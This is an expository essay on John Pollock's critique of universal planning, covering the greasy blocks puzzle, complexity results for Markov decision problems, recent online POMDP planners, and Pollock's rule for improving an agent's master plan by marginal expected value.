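Pollock uses a puzzle that people solve in seconds to show how hard it is to find a best universal plan. There are 300 numbered blocks on a table, and 300 buttons with matching numbers. Pushing a button costs 2 dollars and makes a robot arm try to lift the matching block off the table. Each block that comes off earns 100 dollars. The arm always lifts a dry block but lifts a greasy one only one time in ten, and each block has a 0.5 chance of being greasy. The player has 300 turns, and on each she may push one button or do nothing. Between turns she may pay 1 dollar to look at the table and see which blocks are still there, but she cannot see which are greasy.

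The first push on any block has a 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55 chance of removing it, so it is worth 55 − 2 = 53 dollars. A block that stays on the table after a push must be greasy, so pushing its button again is worth only 10 − 2 = 8 dollars. The player has just enough turns to try every block, so she should push each button once and never pay to look. Her expected winnings are 300 × 53 = 15,900 dollars. No plan can do better, because she has only 300 pushes and none can be worth more than 53 dollars, whatever she has learned.

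Everyone Pollock gave the puzzle to quickly found this plan. He had also surveyed the planning programs of the time that used probabilities and values. None could solve the puzzle, and most could not even represent it.

### Counting the situations

Pollock thinks the programs failed because they tried to plan for too many situations. If an agent considers 300 properties, each either present or absent, its universal plan must cover 2³⁰⁰ situations, or about 10⁹⁰. Pollock compares this with an estimate of 10⁷⁸ elementary particles in the universe. He thinks people take far more than 300 properties into account.

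In the puzzle, each of the 300 blocks is on or off the table and greasy or dry, so there are 2⁶⁰⁰ possible states, or about 10¹⁸⁰. Pollock writes that this is 52 orders of magnitude more than the number of particles in the universe, but the correct figure is 102.

Since the player cannot see the grease, her plan must depend on what she knows. Pollock calculates that she could reach more than 301³⁰⁰ states of knowledge, or about 10⁷⁴⁴. This is a large overestimate, because it counts each button as if she could push it up to 300 times, when she has only 300 pushes in all. If she never looks, her knowledge depends only on how often she has pushed each button, and there are about 10¹⁷⁹ ways to distribute up to 300 pushes among 300 buttons. Including everything she might learn by looking raises the total to at most about 10²⁶⁸. Even 10¹⁷⁹ states are far too many for any computer to go through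 one by one.

But a universal plan can be a general rule instead of a list. For example, "Push the lowest-numbered button you have not yet pushed, and if there is none, do nothing" prescribes an action for every situation in the puzzle. Pollock accepts that general descriptions like this may work if the world is particularly well behaved, but calls it "preposterous" to suppose that they would enable a real agent to find a universal plan for the real world.

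A counting argument gives him some support. There are 2 to the power 2³⁰⁰ ways to assign one of two actions to each of 2³⁰⁰ situations. Descriptions of up to a million bits can specify fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰¹ of them, so almost all universal plans are too long to store. The best plan may be one of the exceptions, as it is in the puzzle, but an agent cannot assume this.

### Markov decision problems

Researchers usually represent a task like this as a Markov decision problem. They specify the possible states of the world, the available actions, the probability that each action will lead from one state to another, and the reward or penalty for each transition. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and the action. A solution is a policy, which assigns an action to every state, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward.

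If the agent always knows which state it is in, a program can find the best policy by working backwards. If the player could see the grease, then on her last turn she should push the button for a dry block, worth 98 dollars, or for a greasy one, worth 8, if no dry blocks are left. Once the program has computed the value of every state with one turn to go, it can compute the best action with two turns to go, and so on back to the start. This takes little time for a thousand states but is impossible for 10¹⁸⁰.

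In a partially observed Markov decision problem (POMDP), the agent doesn't see the state directly. It keeps a belief, which assigns a probability to each state, and updates it after every action and observation. At the start of the puzzle, for example, the player knows that block 1 is on the table and gives it a 0.5 chance of being greasy. After one push, it is still on the table with probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. If she looks and sees it there, she knows it is greasy. If it has gone, the probability that it was greasy falls to 0.05/0.55, or about 0.09. A policy must assign actions to beliefs instead of states, and there are in general infinitely many beliefs.

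The puzzle ends after 300 turns, but many tasks have no fixed end. For these, researchers usually discount later rewards, multiplying a reward t steps away by γᵗ, where γ is between 0 and 1, to keep the total finite. Pollock argued in 2000 that a real agent has no natural planning horizon. It has some chance of surviving past any given date, and what it could gain or lose after that date might change which policy is best. Discounting makes a horizon unnecessary, but the designer still decides how much late rewards count by choosing γ.

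### How hard the general problem is

Computer scientists measure the difficulty of a type of problem by how quickly the necessary time or memory grows with the length of the problem's description. They generally regard an algorithm as efficient if it runs in polynomial time, which means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of that length, such as its square. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, classified the task of finding an optimal policy according to what the agent can observe:

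| What the agent observes | Difficulty | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| The whole state | P-complete | Polynomial time is enough, but running many processors in parallel most likely cannot make the task very fast |
| Part of the state | PSPACE-complete | As hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory |
| Nothing | NP-complete | As hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time |

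Most researchers believe that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for the problems in the last two rows, though nobody has proved it. Partial observation is the hardest case because a plan may have to branch after every observation, whereas an agent that observes nothing needs only a fixed sequence of actions. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also found that even after unlimited computing in advance, an agent most likely could not carry out an optimal policy with a polynomial amount of time and memory.

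The first row of the table assumes that the description lists every state, so it is less encouraging than it looks. The rules of the greasy blocks puzzle fit into a paragraph, but a list of its states would have 10¹⁸⁰ entries. According to *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards*, describing states by their properties instead of listing them generally increases the difficulty exponentially, for example from polynomial to exponential time. *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* (Mundhenk and colleagues, 2000) reports that for some very compact descriptions, provably no algorithm can compute the optimal policy in polynomial time.

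Even a nearly optimal policy is hard to find. Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk's *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* shows that, for several kinds of POMDP, no polynomial-time algorithm is likely to guarantee a policy whose value is within a fixed factor, or a fixed amount, of the best policy's value.

Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999), in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning and Infinite-Horizon Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems*, proved that no algorithm, however long it runs, can determine for every probabilistic planning problem whether some plan has a chance of success above a given threshold. They proved similar results for POMDPs that go on for ever. A later article, *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, specifies that the results require an agent with only probabilistic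 information about the state and an infinite or indefinite time to act. The greasy blocks puzzle lasts only 300 turns, so a computer with enough time could check every plan. It could also do so for a finite robot with a maximum lifespan.

Madani and colleagues extend their results to approximate versions of these problems, but discounting usually makes approximation possible. If an agent can earn at most 1 per step and γ is 0.95, everything after step 200 adds less than 0.001 to the total. A program can ignore those steps and still find a policy whose value is extremely close to the best. However, it cannot always determine whether the best value is exactly at the threshold or slightly above it.

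All these results concern the worst case. They imply that any algorithm will be too slow for some problems, or will fail on them, but not that a particular problem is hard. For example, the greasy blocks puzzle is a POMDP, but people solve it almost at once. Worst-case results are more worrying for an agent like Pollock's planetary rover, since its designers cannot restrict it to easy problems.

They also pose a difficulty for Pollock's own rule, which requires an agent to judge whether a change would raise the expected value of its master plan. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* proves that calculating the expected value of even one small policy is complete for PP, a class of problems between NP and PSPACE. So even an agent that considers only short plans cannot count on calculating their values exactly.

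But estimates are usually good enough. A program can simulate a plan many times and average the results. If the plan's total value always lies between 0 and 100, an average of 10,000 runs has a standard error of at most 0.5, however many states there are. This won't show which of two almost equal plans is better, but then the choice hardly matters. A maximiser who wants only a good approximation can use the same method, so maximising requires exact calculation no more than satisficing does.

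### Splitting the puzzle into small problems

The greasy blocks puzzle is easy because each block can be considered almost separately. In a method for such cases called parallel decomposition, a program solves a small problem for each source of value and then combines the solutions. Pollock, in *Some Logical Conundrums for Decision-Theoretic Contingency Planning*, doubts that this method works here. If there were only one block, he argues, the player should push its button, look, and repeat until the block came off. The solution to the full puzzle involves no looking and no repeated pushes, so he sees no obvious way to build it from 300 single-block solutions.

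His solution for a single block is not quite the best. Once the player knows a block is greasy, the expected cost of removing it is 3/0.1 = 30 dollars if she looks after every push, but 7/0.271, or about 25.80 dollars, if she looks after every third push. But he is right that she should keep trying when she has nothing else to do with her turns.

In the full puzzle she could use those turns on other blocks, which the small problems leave out. Suppose we charge her an extra 20 dollars for each push, to represent what she could have gained on another block. The first push on a block is now worth 33 dollars and another push on a greasy block loses 12, so the solution to each small problem is to push once and not look. Combining the 300 solutions gives the correct plan for the whole puzzle, and any extra charge between 8 and 53 dollars would give the same result.

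The extra charge also lets us prove that pushing each button once is optimal. With the charge, no plan can be worth more than 300 × 33 = 9,900 dollars. A plan with at most 300 pushes pays at most 300 × 20 = 6,000 dollars in extra charges, so removing them cannot raise its value above 15,900 dollars. Pushing each button once reaches this limit. The proof requires solving only one small problem instead of searching through 10¹⁷⁹ states of knowledge.

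A similar argument works when the best plan is less obvious. Suppose the player has 400 turns. She could push every button once, look once, and use her remaining 100 pushes on blocks that are still there, of which there will be about 135. This plan is worth about 15,900 − 1 + 800 = 16,699 dollars. No plan can be worth more than 16,700 dollars, because at most 300 pushes can be worth 53 dollars each and the other 100 can be worth at most 8 dollars each. So she knows her plan is within about a dollar of the best, even if she doesn't know what the best plan is.

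This kind of reasoning also works when the blocks are not independent. Pollock describes a version in which exactly half of them are greasy, so learning about one block changes the probabilities for the others. He calculates that one type of planning program would have to store 2³⁰⁰ probabilities. But the 150 dry blocks can earn at most 98 dollars each, and every other push is worth at most 8, so no plan can be worth more than 150 × 98 + 150 × 8 = 15,900 dollars. Pushing each button once reaches this limit, so it is still optimal.

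Some of Pollock's other large numbers depend on distinctions that make no difference. The player can push the buttons in 300! orders, or about 10⁶¹⁴, and a program that treats each order as a separate plan has that many equally good plans to compare. As he notes, a program that leaves the order open has only one plan to consider. He also considers programs that group similar states, and estimates that they would still need 2³⁰⁰ groups, one for each set of buttons. But the blocks are all alike, so only the number of buttons pushed matters, and the program needs just 301 groups, one for each number from 0 to 300.

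A huge number of states therefore doesn't by itself make a problem hard. Pollock claims only that existing methods could not solve the puzzle, not that decomposition never could. He concludes that researchers should look for planners that build plans from small parts, which is compatible with solving the puzzle by decomposition. The rover's problems are harder to divide because its choice of route affects so many of its other choices.

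### Reasoning that never finishes

Pollock's other objection is that an agent may be unable to tell when it has found the best plan. Suppose a delivery robot has to make sure that nothing will interfere with its plan, and its reasoning includes first-order logic, which can express claims about "all" and "some". A program can eventually prove anything that follows from the robot's beliefs. But when a conclusion does not follow, the program may search for ever, and no program can recognise every such case. So the robot can eventually confirm any threat that its beliefs imply, but it may never be able to confirm that there is none.

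Defeasible reasoning makes this worse. The robot might assume that a bridge is open unless it has a reason to think otherwise. To be certain that no further reasoning will overturn this assumption, it must establish that no such reason follows from its beliefs, and it cannot always do this. Pollock cites work by Israel and Reiter in 1980 showing that, in general, no program can even list all the conclusions of defeasible reasoning. Pollock had also proved that if finding threats to a plan requires defeasible reasoning, no program can list every planning problem with its correct solutions.

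An agent that waited until it had finished reasoning might therefore never act, which is one reason Pollock makes every adoption of a plan defeasible. He is right to do so, and deadlines would be reason enough even if the reasoning were certain to end. A robot that must deliver a package by noon cannot spend a year reasoning first.

An agent can sometimes prove that a plan is best according to its model of the world, but it cannot prove in the same way that the model is complete. The player in the greasy blocks puzzle can prove in a few lines that a plan is best, but her proof assumes that the rules include everything that matters. In a real room she might find a cloth to wipe the blocks dry, or a second robot arm with a better grip, and no calculation based on the original rules could exclude this.

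### Planning from the current situation

Programs called online planners avoid computing a universal plan by planning only for the situation they are in. *VOiLA* (2026) describes how they work for POMDPs. The planner keeps a belief about the current state, often as a large sample of states that might be the true one. It simulates possible futures from these states and estimates the value of each action it could take next. It then carries out the action that looks best, observes what happens, updates its belief and plans again. It spends little or no time on situations it is unlikely to reach.

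These planners can handle very large numbers of states. Hoerger, Sudrajat and Kurniawati (2025), in *Vectorized Online POMDP Planning*, tested a planner called VOPP, which runs tens of thousands of simulations at once on a graphics processor. In one task, a simulated robot had to cross a grid of 169 squares without knowing where all the obstacles were. This task has 169 × 2¹²⁴ states (about 4 × 10³⁹). VOPP reached the goal in 94 per cent of 200 trials, while three older planners succeeded in 77, 75 and 21 per cent. When VOPP's planning time per step increased from a hundredth of a second to one second, its average reward rose from 8.8 to 11.9.

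Another task used to test VOPP resembles the greasy blocks puzzle. Two robots explore a map with 50 rocks, each of which is good or bad, and use an unreliable sensor to decide which ones to sample. At every step they choose from 3,025 combinations of actions. When VOPP had one second to plan each step, the robots sampled 84 per cent of the good rocks and 5 per cent of the bad ones. The available versions of the older planners crashed on a problem of this size.

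Hoerger and colleagues also simulated a robot crossing a hall of 300 people, each either curious and likely to approach the robot or shy and likely to move away. The robot could see where people were but had to infer their characters from their movements. Like the problem facing Pollock's agent, the hall had 300 two-valued properties, but the planner modelled only the six people nearest to the robot, who have 2⁶ = 64 combinations of characters. The robot crossed the hall in every trial. It bumped into an average of 0 people per crossing when everyone was shy and 0.8 when everyone was curious.

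Planning many steps ahead is a more serious obstacle than the number of states. *Think Fast and Far* (Liang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing online planners tend to perform poorly when they must look more than 15 steps ahead. The paper's own planner, ROP-RAS3, uses a very fast route-finding program to propose whole sequences of movements, then evaluates them while allowing for uncertainty. Its test tasks required looking up to 3,000 steps ahead. In a maze that takes at least 100 steps to cross, it succeeded in 80 or 90 per cent of 30 runs, depending on how it chose places to head for. Several other planners never succeeded, and following the proposed routes without planning for uncertainty worked in at most half the runs. ROP-RAS3 was less reliable in a three-dimensional course with 100 obstacles, where it reached the goal in about two-thirds of runs.

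Liang and colleagues prove a limit on the error of a simplified version of their method that depends on how many actions and states the program samples and how far ahead it looks, but not on the total number of states. However, the work grows exponentially with the number of steps. If the program samples ten actions at each step and ten possible results of each action, looking 15 steps ahead produces 100¹⁵ = 10³⁰ branches. The proposed routes are useful because they group movements into longer sequences, which reduces the number of separate decisions. The program also penalises departures from the kinds of routes that the route-finder proposes, so the policy it is trying to find may differ from the one with the highest expected value.

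Online planning can be fast enough for driving. *Vec-QMDP* (2026) reports a planner that plans in as little as 9 milliseconds on nuPlan, a large benchmark of traffic situations, and gets its best scores within 14 milliseconds.

In 2000 Pollock bet that planners based on Markov decision problems would never succeed in even moderately complex environments, however cleverly they grouped states. That now looks too pessimistic, although most of these results come from simulations. He was right that agents would have to plan locally, since none of these programs computes a universal plan. But the programs still use expected value to choose among the actions they consider, and more computing time generally brings them closer to the best policy for the problem as their designers have defined it. The robot in the crowded hall did well with a model of six people because its designers had judged that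 the other 294 could be ignored, and it had no way to find out if that judgement was wrong.

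## Gold and silver in one truck: judging a plan by what it adds to the others

An agent that plans locally builds up many small plans and must decide whether to add each new one to the rest. The value of a new plan can depend on the agent's other plans, as with the charger beside office 2. Pollock gives further examples. A task that uses a lot of power will probably succeed if the battery is full, but not if the agent's other plans will have drained it by then. Recharging the battery is worth little if the agent is about to replace it. Moving a load by truck takes more driving if an earlier plan leaves the truck on the other side of town.

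A new plan can also reduce the value of older ones. Suppose a new plan would be worth 10 on its own, but it uses a truck that the agent needs for an older plan worth 40. If the agent adopts the new plan and the older one fails as a result, the agent loses 30 overall. An agent that evaluated only the new plan would expect to gain 10.

### The master plan and the rule

Pollock solves this by evaluating the agent's master plan, which merges all the local plans the agent has adopted. The master plan is much smaller than a universal plan because it covers only the circumstances that appear in some local plan. If an agent has thirty local plans, each with ten instructions of the form "if C is true, do A", its master plan has 300 instructions. A universal plan for the same 300 conditions could need as many as 2³⁰⁰.

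Master plans avoid the problem of extra errands, which distorted the comparison of local plans in the office example. A master plan contains everything the agent currently intends to do, so the agent won't run a useful errand that is missing from it unless it changes its mind. Pollock describes the expected value of a master plan as how much better the agent expects the world to be if it adopts that plan.

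Let M be the master plan, C a change to it, and MΔC the master plan after the change. The marginal expected value of the change is

MEV(C,M) = EV(MΔC) − EV(M)

A change can add plans, delete plans, or do both. Altering a plan counts as deleting the old version and adding the new one. Under locally global planning, it is rational to make a change if and only if its marginal expected value is positive.

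Pollock begins with a simpler rule, under which the agent adopts a plan if and only if adding it raises the value of the master plan. He rejects this rule partly because of cases like the following. A robot truck plans to refuel at one station, then discovers a cheaper one. Adding a second stop would gain nothing, because the truck can fill its tank only once. To benefit from the cheaper station, it must add the new plan and delete the old one in the same change.

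The office robot shows how the final rule avoids the earlier difficulty. Suppose the robot's master plan is to deliver the document to office 1, which is worth 10. It may replace this with a plan to deliver to office 2 and recharge, because that is worth 13. It may then switch the delivery back to office 1, which brings the total to 15. It could also have reached 15 by adding the recharging to its original plan. Under Pollock's rule, a better competitor only gives the robot a way to improve its plan, and the robot always has a plan to act on.

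### A loop with no exit

An agent that follows the rule runs a simple program, which Pollock sets out as a diagram:

1. Let the master plan M be the null plan, which is to do nothing.
2. Choose a possible change C.
3. Try to compute MEV(C,M).
4. If it is positive, make the change, so that MΔC becomes the new M.
5. Return to step 2.

The null plan is a baseline, but it can still lead to harm. If an approaching sandstorm would do 100 units of damage to a rover that stayed where it was, a plan that reduced the damage to 20 would have a marginal expected value of 80, even though the rover would still end up worse off than before the storm.

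The loop never ends, so the agent acts while it is running, carrying out whatever the master plan prescribes at the time. Pollock calls this kind of program an evolutionary planner and thinks it should direct an agent's "entire life" instead of solving one problem after another.

The diagram doesn't specify how to choose a change in step 2, and step 3 includes the word "try" because the computation may fail. Pollock acknowledges that a complete theory must explain how an agent selects the changes it considers. He suspects that there are several good methods, and that the best one depends on the agent's circumstances and computing power.

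### How an agent gets stuck

Pollock's example of the gold and the silver shows how much depends on step 2. The agent has a ton of each metal to take to the same destination, and its truck is built to carry one ton. Both will fit, but the load might damage the springs. Pollock gives no figures, so suppose that delivering the gold alone is worth 50, delivering the silver alone is worth 40, and delivering both on one trip is worth 70 after allowing for the risk to the springs. If the agent has time for two trips, delivering the metals separately is worth 90 in total.

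| Current master plan | Change | Value after the change | MEV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (0) | Add a trip with the gold | 50 | +50 |
| Gold trip (50) | Add a trip with the silver | 90 | +40 |
| Nothing (0) | Add one trip with both metals | 70 | +70 |
| One trip with both (70) | Replace it with the gold trip | 50 | −20 |
| One trip with both (70) | Replace it with the silver trip | 40 | −30 |
| One trip with both (70) | Replace it with both separate trips | 90 | +20 |

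An agent that starts with nothing can reach a value of 90 in two small improvements, by adopting the gold trip and then the silver trip. But if it first thinks of taking both metals together, it adopts that plan, and neither separate trip is then an improvement by itself. To reach 90, the agent has to delete the joint plan and add both separate trips in a single change. Pollock noticed this problem in the workshop paper of 2000, where the second metal was lead.

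The rule permits this change because its marginal expected value is 20. But an agent that considers only replacing one plan with one other will never evaluate it, so the agent can run the loop forever without finding an improvement, and its master plan will still be worth 20 less than it could be.

Choosing the biggest improvement at each step doesn't help. An agent with no plans would gain 70 from the single trip, 50 from the gold or 40 from the silver. If it always takes the largest gain, it chooses the single trip and gets stuck, while an agent that happens to start with the gold may do better.

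The agent also can't avoid the problem by learning always to make separate trips, because they are sometimes worse. Suppose the truck has time for only two trips, and a new job is to fetch timber worth 30. Taking the metals together and then fetching the timber is worth 100. If the agent has planned separate trips for the gold and the silver, replacing the silver trip with the timber trip lowers the total from 90 to 80, and replacing the gold trip lowers it to 70. To reach 100, the agent must delete both plans and add two others.

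The agent could let itself delete and add more plans at a time, but for any fixed limit there are cases in which it would still get stuck. Suppose it has three loads and must carry them either one at a time or all together. Each load is worth 30 on a separate trip, and a single trip with all three is worth 70. If the agent has adopted the single trip and can add no more than two plans at once, it will never discover that three separate trips are worth 90, because two are worth only 60. With more loads, an agent with a higher limit can get stuck in the same way.

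Removing the limit is not practical either. An agent with 1,000 adopted plans and 100 new ones to consider has 100,000 ways to replace one old plan with one new one, 4,950,000 ways to replace one old plan with two new ones, and about 10³³¹ ways to delete any number of old plans and add any number of new ones.

Pollock proposes a more selective search. The agent constructs one new plan, looks for adopted plans that interfere with it, and considers changing the new plan and the old ones together. This is enough to find the cheaper fuel station. In the truck example, the agent would discover that the gold trip interferes with the single trip, but it would still lose 20 if it replaced one with the other.

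The search needs an extra step. Before rejecting a replacement, the agent could check whether it leaves any goal without a plan, and make a new plan for that goal. Replacing the single trip with the gold trip leaves the silver undelivered, so the agent would add a silver trip and then be evaluating the change worth 20. Describing the change differently could also help. A driver might see leaving the silver behind and coming back for it as one small alteration to the trip, although Pollock's definition counts it as one deletion and two additions.

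Alternatively, the agent could compare every combination of the plans that concern the truck. It has thought of three such plans, which make only eight combinations, including doing nothing. Even 20 plans would make about a million, which a computer can compare quickly if each is easy to evaluate. This resembles an earlier rule of Pollock's. According to Hitchcock's *Pollock on Practical Reasoning*, Pollock held in 1995 that a rational agent adopts a plan at least as good as any competing plan under consideration. In the workshop paper, Pollock objects that an agent with 300 local plans would have 2³⁰⁰ combinations to consider. But his objection applies only if the agent has to combine all of its plans, and it can decide how to load the truck without reconsidering unrelated plans, such as its plan for lunch.

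Pollock's rule is a test of whether a change is rational and doesn't include a way to find changes, so an agent that gets stuck while following it does not refute it. But Pollock offers the rule as a guide for agents that cannot consider everything, and how they find changes may matter more than the test they apply to each one.

### Evaluating a thousand plans

Applying the test is also a large task. Pollock thinks a sophisticated agent might well have 1,000 local plans with an average of ten steps each, drawn from 1,000 possible actions. Its master plan would then have 10,000 steps. For comparison, he cites BLACKBOX, a state-of-the-art planning program at the time, which could find a plan of 105 steps in a world with 10¹⁶ possible states, about as many as 53 yes-or-no properties can produce.

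Pollock therefore wants the agent to plan for each goal separately rather than construct or evaluate its master plan as a whole. The agent should assume that each new plan doesn't interfere with the others and add up their values. When it discovers that some plans do interfere, it should evaluate those together and use the result in the sum.

Suppose the agent has 1,000 plans worth 10 each, so it first estimates their total value at 10,000. It then finds that two of them need the same tool and are worth only 12 together, which reduces the estimate to 9,992. Later it discovers that a third plan would provide a second tool, and that the three together are worth 25. Replacing the pair's 12 and the third plan's 10 with 25 raises the estimate to 9,995.

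The agent needs even less than this to evaluate a change. Suppose a change affects only a small group of plans, G, and turns it into G′. If the remaining plans, R, are independent of both, the master plan is worth EV(G) + EV(R) before the change and EV(G′) + EV(R) afterwards. R makes no difference to the comparison, so

MEV(C,M) = EV(G′) − EV(G)

An agent with 10,000 steps in its master plan can therefore decide how to load the truck by considering only a few trips, if it has correctly identified the plans that matter.

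Even a small group can be hard to evaluate if its plans leave the order of some steps open. Ten steps that can come in any order have 3,628,800 possible orders, and some may be better than others. In 2000, Pollock defined the expected value of such a plan as the average over all the orders, weighted by how likely the agent is to follow each one. *Against Optimality* uses the value of the worst order instead, and advises the agent to rule out orders it finds inferior. For example, a plan with two equally likely orders, worth 90 and 70, is worth 80 on the first definition and 70 on the second. An agent whose current plan is worth 75 should therefore switch to this one on the first definition but not on the second.

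Adding up the values of the plans also leaves out what the agent might plan later. Suppose an errand worth 3 would occupy the truck all day, and there is a 0.2 chance that a job worth 40 will turn up at noon. Keeping the truck free is worth 0.2 × 40 = 8, so the agent should not start the errand. But if it counts only the plans it has adopted, the errand appears to add 3. The agent can drop the errand only if the better job turns up before the truck leaves.

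### Four assumptions about plans

Pollock expects this piecemeal method to work because of four assumptions, and he thinks an agent may accept each one until it finds a reason not to.

Pollock assumes that the rough plans an agent first constructs will normally have positive expected value. An agent can start from a goal and work backwards, asking what would achieve it, what that would require, and so on until it reaches conditions that already hold. To deliver the gold, for example, it needs a loaded truck, and for that it needs a fuelled truck where the gold is. Goals are valuable by definition, so a plan made this way, unlike one made at random, should have positive expected value if the agent keeps track of the costs. As Hitchcock explains, Pollock treats this as a presumption that side effects can defeat.

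The method also has to cover goals that the agent does not have yet. Pollock's example is a traveller who takes a gun into tiger country, although escaping from a tiger will become a goal only if one appears. He suggests multiplying the value of such a goal by the probability that it will arise. If there is a 0.02 chance of meeting a tiger and escaping is worth 1,000, the goal is worth 20. A gun that raises the chance of escaping by 0.6 is then worth 12, and if carrying it has a value of −5, the plan to take it adds 7.

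Pollock admits that planners working backwards from goals were much slower than the best programs of the time. But the faster programs needed all the information relevant to the problem. To plan how to adopt a kitten, he says, such a program would need information about every kitten in the world. He hopes that probabilities and values will help an agent direct its search, but does not show that they will.

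If this first assumption fails, most of the plans the agent constructs will have negative value, and it will reject them when it evaluates them. This doesn't necessarily make its master plan worse, but it wastes time, and the agent could run out of time before improving the master plan much.

The next assumption is that the expected value of two merged plans is ordinarily the sum of their separate values. For example, separate trips with the gold and the silver are worth 50 + 40 = 90. The assumption fails if the agent adds the gold trip to the single trip with both metals. The sum would be 70 + 50 = 120, but the truck can deliver the gold only once, so the master plan is worth 70 less the cost of a useless journey.

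Pollock defends the assumption with two principles. The first is that if an agent knows how probable P is given Q, and has no reason to think that R makes a difference, it may expect P to be equally probable given both Q and R. For instance, an agent that knows how often its truck starts in the morning needn't ask whether this depends on its plan to write a letter. The second is that, unless there is a reason to think otherwise, something good adds the same value whatever else is true. Pollock argues that if this failed too often, agents could not work out the value of complex situations from simpler ones, and could not reason about expected value. He also thinks that situations cause value, and that we normally expect unrelated events not to affect one another.

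These arguments support presuming that plans' values add when an agent knows nothing about how the plans are connected. They don't show that values usually add, and an agent often knows of a connection, such as two plans using the same truck. An agent has reason to hope that values add, because value would otherwise be too hard to calculate, but that difficulty isn't evidence that they do.

The assumption is more demanding than it looks because the master plan is so large. Suppose that any two plans have a 1 in 100 chance of interfering, independently of other pairs. A new plan will almost always be compatible with any one other plan, but it has to be compatible with 1,000 of them, and the chance of this is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. For a 90 per cent chance of no interference, the chance of interfering with each plan could be only about 1 in 10,000. In practice, interference will be concentrated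 among plans that use the same things at the same time, so a new plan is more likely to fit in than this calculation suggests. But an agent that does most of its work with one truck and one battery should still expect the assumption to fail often.

The agent must therefore be able to find these interactions, which is Pollock's third assumption. He proposes that, for each probability on which a plan depends, the agent should search the master plan for anything that would change it. For example, if the plan to deliver the gold depends on the truck being nearby, the agent should look for plans that would move the truck. It should also look for anything that changes the value of a goal or the cost of a step. In Pollock's example, a plan to eat vanilla ice cream is worth less if another plan has the agent eating a dill pickle first. The agent should look for beneficial interactions too, such as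 when two plans share a step that it needs to perform only once.

Checking the plans two at a time would not be enough. Three errands that each use 40 per cent of the battery's charge are compatible in pairs, but the agent cannot do all three without recharging. An agent with 1,000 plans would have to check a new plan against 499,500 pairs, and against far more groups of three or more. With the battery, the agent can easily avoid this problem by keeping a running total of the charge its plans will use. But its designers must know in advance that the battery needs a running total, and they may not foresee everything the agent's plans will compete for.

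Pollock is confident that programs can search for interference, but says it "remains to be seen" whether they can do so efficiently. He has also shown that no program can be sure of finding every threat, so the most he can assume here is that feasible reasoning will reveal the important exceptions in time.

This assumption is the most dangerous one to get wrong, because an agent that overlooks the damage a new plan does to an old one will judge a harmful change to be an improvement. The loop guarantees that the master plan keeps getting better, as Pollock describes, only if the agent evaluates each change correctly. Otherwise the master plan may get worse while appearing to improve at every step.

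Random errors can do the same. Suppose an agent considers 100 changes, each of which would lower the value of the master plan by 1, and its estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5. It will judge about 42 of the changes to be improvements, and if it makes them all, it will lose 42. If it makes a change only when the estimated gain is more than 5, it will make about 12. Requiring a margin also means missing some real improvements, but an agent that has to rely on rough estimates may do better with one than by accepting every change that appears to have positive value.

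The last assumption is that an agent can often repair interference without replanning from scratch. It might reorder the steps, delivering the gold before it sends the truck away as part of another plan, or add a step that prevents the problem, such as refuelling on the way. Pollock defends this assumption mainly on the grounds that programs for planning without probabilities already used such repairs. When repairs fail, the agent must give up one of the plans and look for another way to achieve its goal. He sees no reason to expect this to make planning intractable in general.

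Pollock points out that an agent can be more confident of driving across town by some route than by any particular one. If there are two routes, each with an independent 0.8 chance of being clear, a plan to use a particular one has a 0.8 chance of success, while a plan to use whichever is clear has a 0.96 chance. Leaving the route open also makes repairs easier, because if one route is blocked, the agent can switch to another and leave the rest of its master plan alone. Pollock notes that the agent would then have to evaluate its master plan at several levels of detail, and leaves this for further work.

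If repairs often fail, the agent has to make larger changes, and may get stuck because it never considers the right one. Its master plan may then be much worse than it could be, but the agent will still be right about what the plan is worth.

### Whether the procedure suits a limited agent

An agent that evaluates its plans in this way must keep a record of them, estimate the value of each new one, search for interference between them, repair any it finds, and remember which of its conclusions are provisional. Critics have objected that a procedure designed for agents with limits may be more complicated than the idealised one it replaces, and may itself be too much for the agent. Standard decision theory doesn't require agents to reason about their own limits.

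The objection is only partly fair. The idealised procedure is simpler to describe, but no agent could carry it out in a complex world. An agent also doesn't have to consider its whole master plan for every small decision. Pollock objects to replanning everything because someone who wanted a sandwich for lunch would have to replan their entire life. In a summary of *Thinking about Acting* in *Publications*, Pollock (2013) claims that there are computationally feasible ways to improve a master plan, based on provisional reasoning about values and probabilities. But a procedure can be less demanding than an impossible one and still not be feasible, and Pollock had not measured how much computing his own would need.

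People also make mistakes when they follow complicated procedures. Suppose a careful method gains 10 when someone follows it correctly but loses 20 when they make a mistake, which happens three times in ten. On average it gains 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. A crude method that reliably gains 4 would be better for them, although the careful one is better for anyone who never makes mistakes. Such mistakes matter less for a robot, which can repeat a long calculation without losing concentration, but they matter more if Pollock's theory is supposed to tell people what they should do, given all their actual limitations.

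Another objection is that a procedure can be inefficient even if each of its parts is efficient. In the truck example, taking the largest gain at each step leaves the agent with a plan worth 70 instead of 90. Similarly, an excellent method of detecting interference is of little use to an agent that constructs poor plans and then spends its time examining them thoroughly. So even if each part of the procedure is sensible, it does not follow that the agent should divide its effort among the parts as Pollock suggests.

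Critics also object that an agent following Pollock's procedure calculates carefully whether each local plan adds value but examines the overall shape of its master plan much less closely. A haulage company could plan every delivery well and still be in the wrong business. The rule would permit the company to change its business if that had positive marginal expected value. But the change might require replacing hundreds of plans, and a search that starts with one new local plan is unlikely to find it.

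Pollock's way of dividing limited thought can lead to bad results, but this does not refute it, because every way will lead to some. However, he has not shown that his leads to fewer than the alternatives. An agent that occasionally set its deliveries aside to reconsider its general aims would plan some deliveries less well, but might avoid a larger mistake. Whether it would do better than Pollock's agent probably depends on how often circumstances change and how closely the agent's plans are connected. Researchers would have to build both agents and give them the same tasks to find out.

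### A theory without a program

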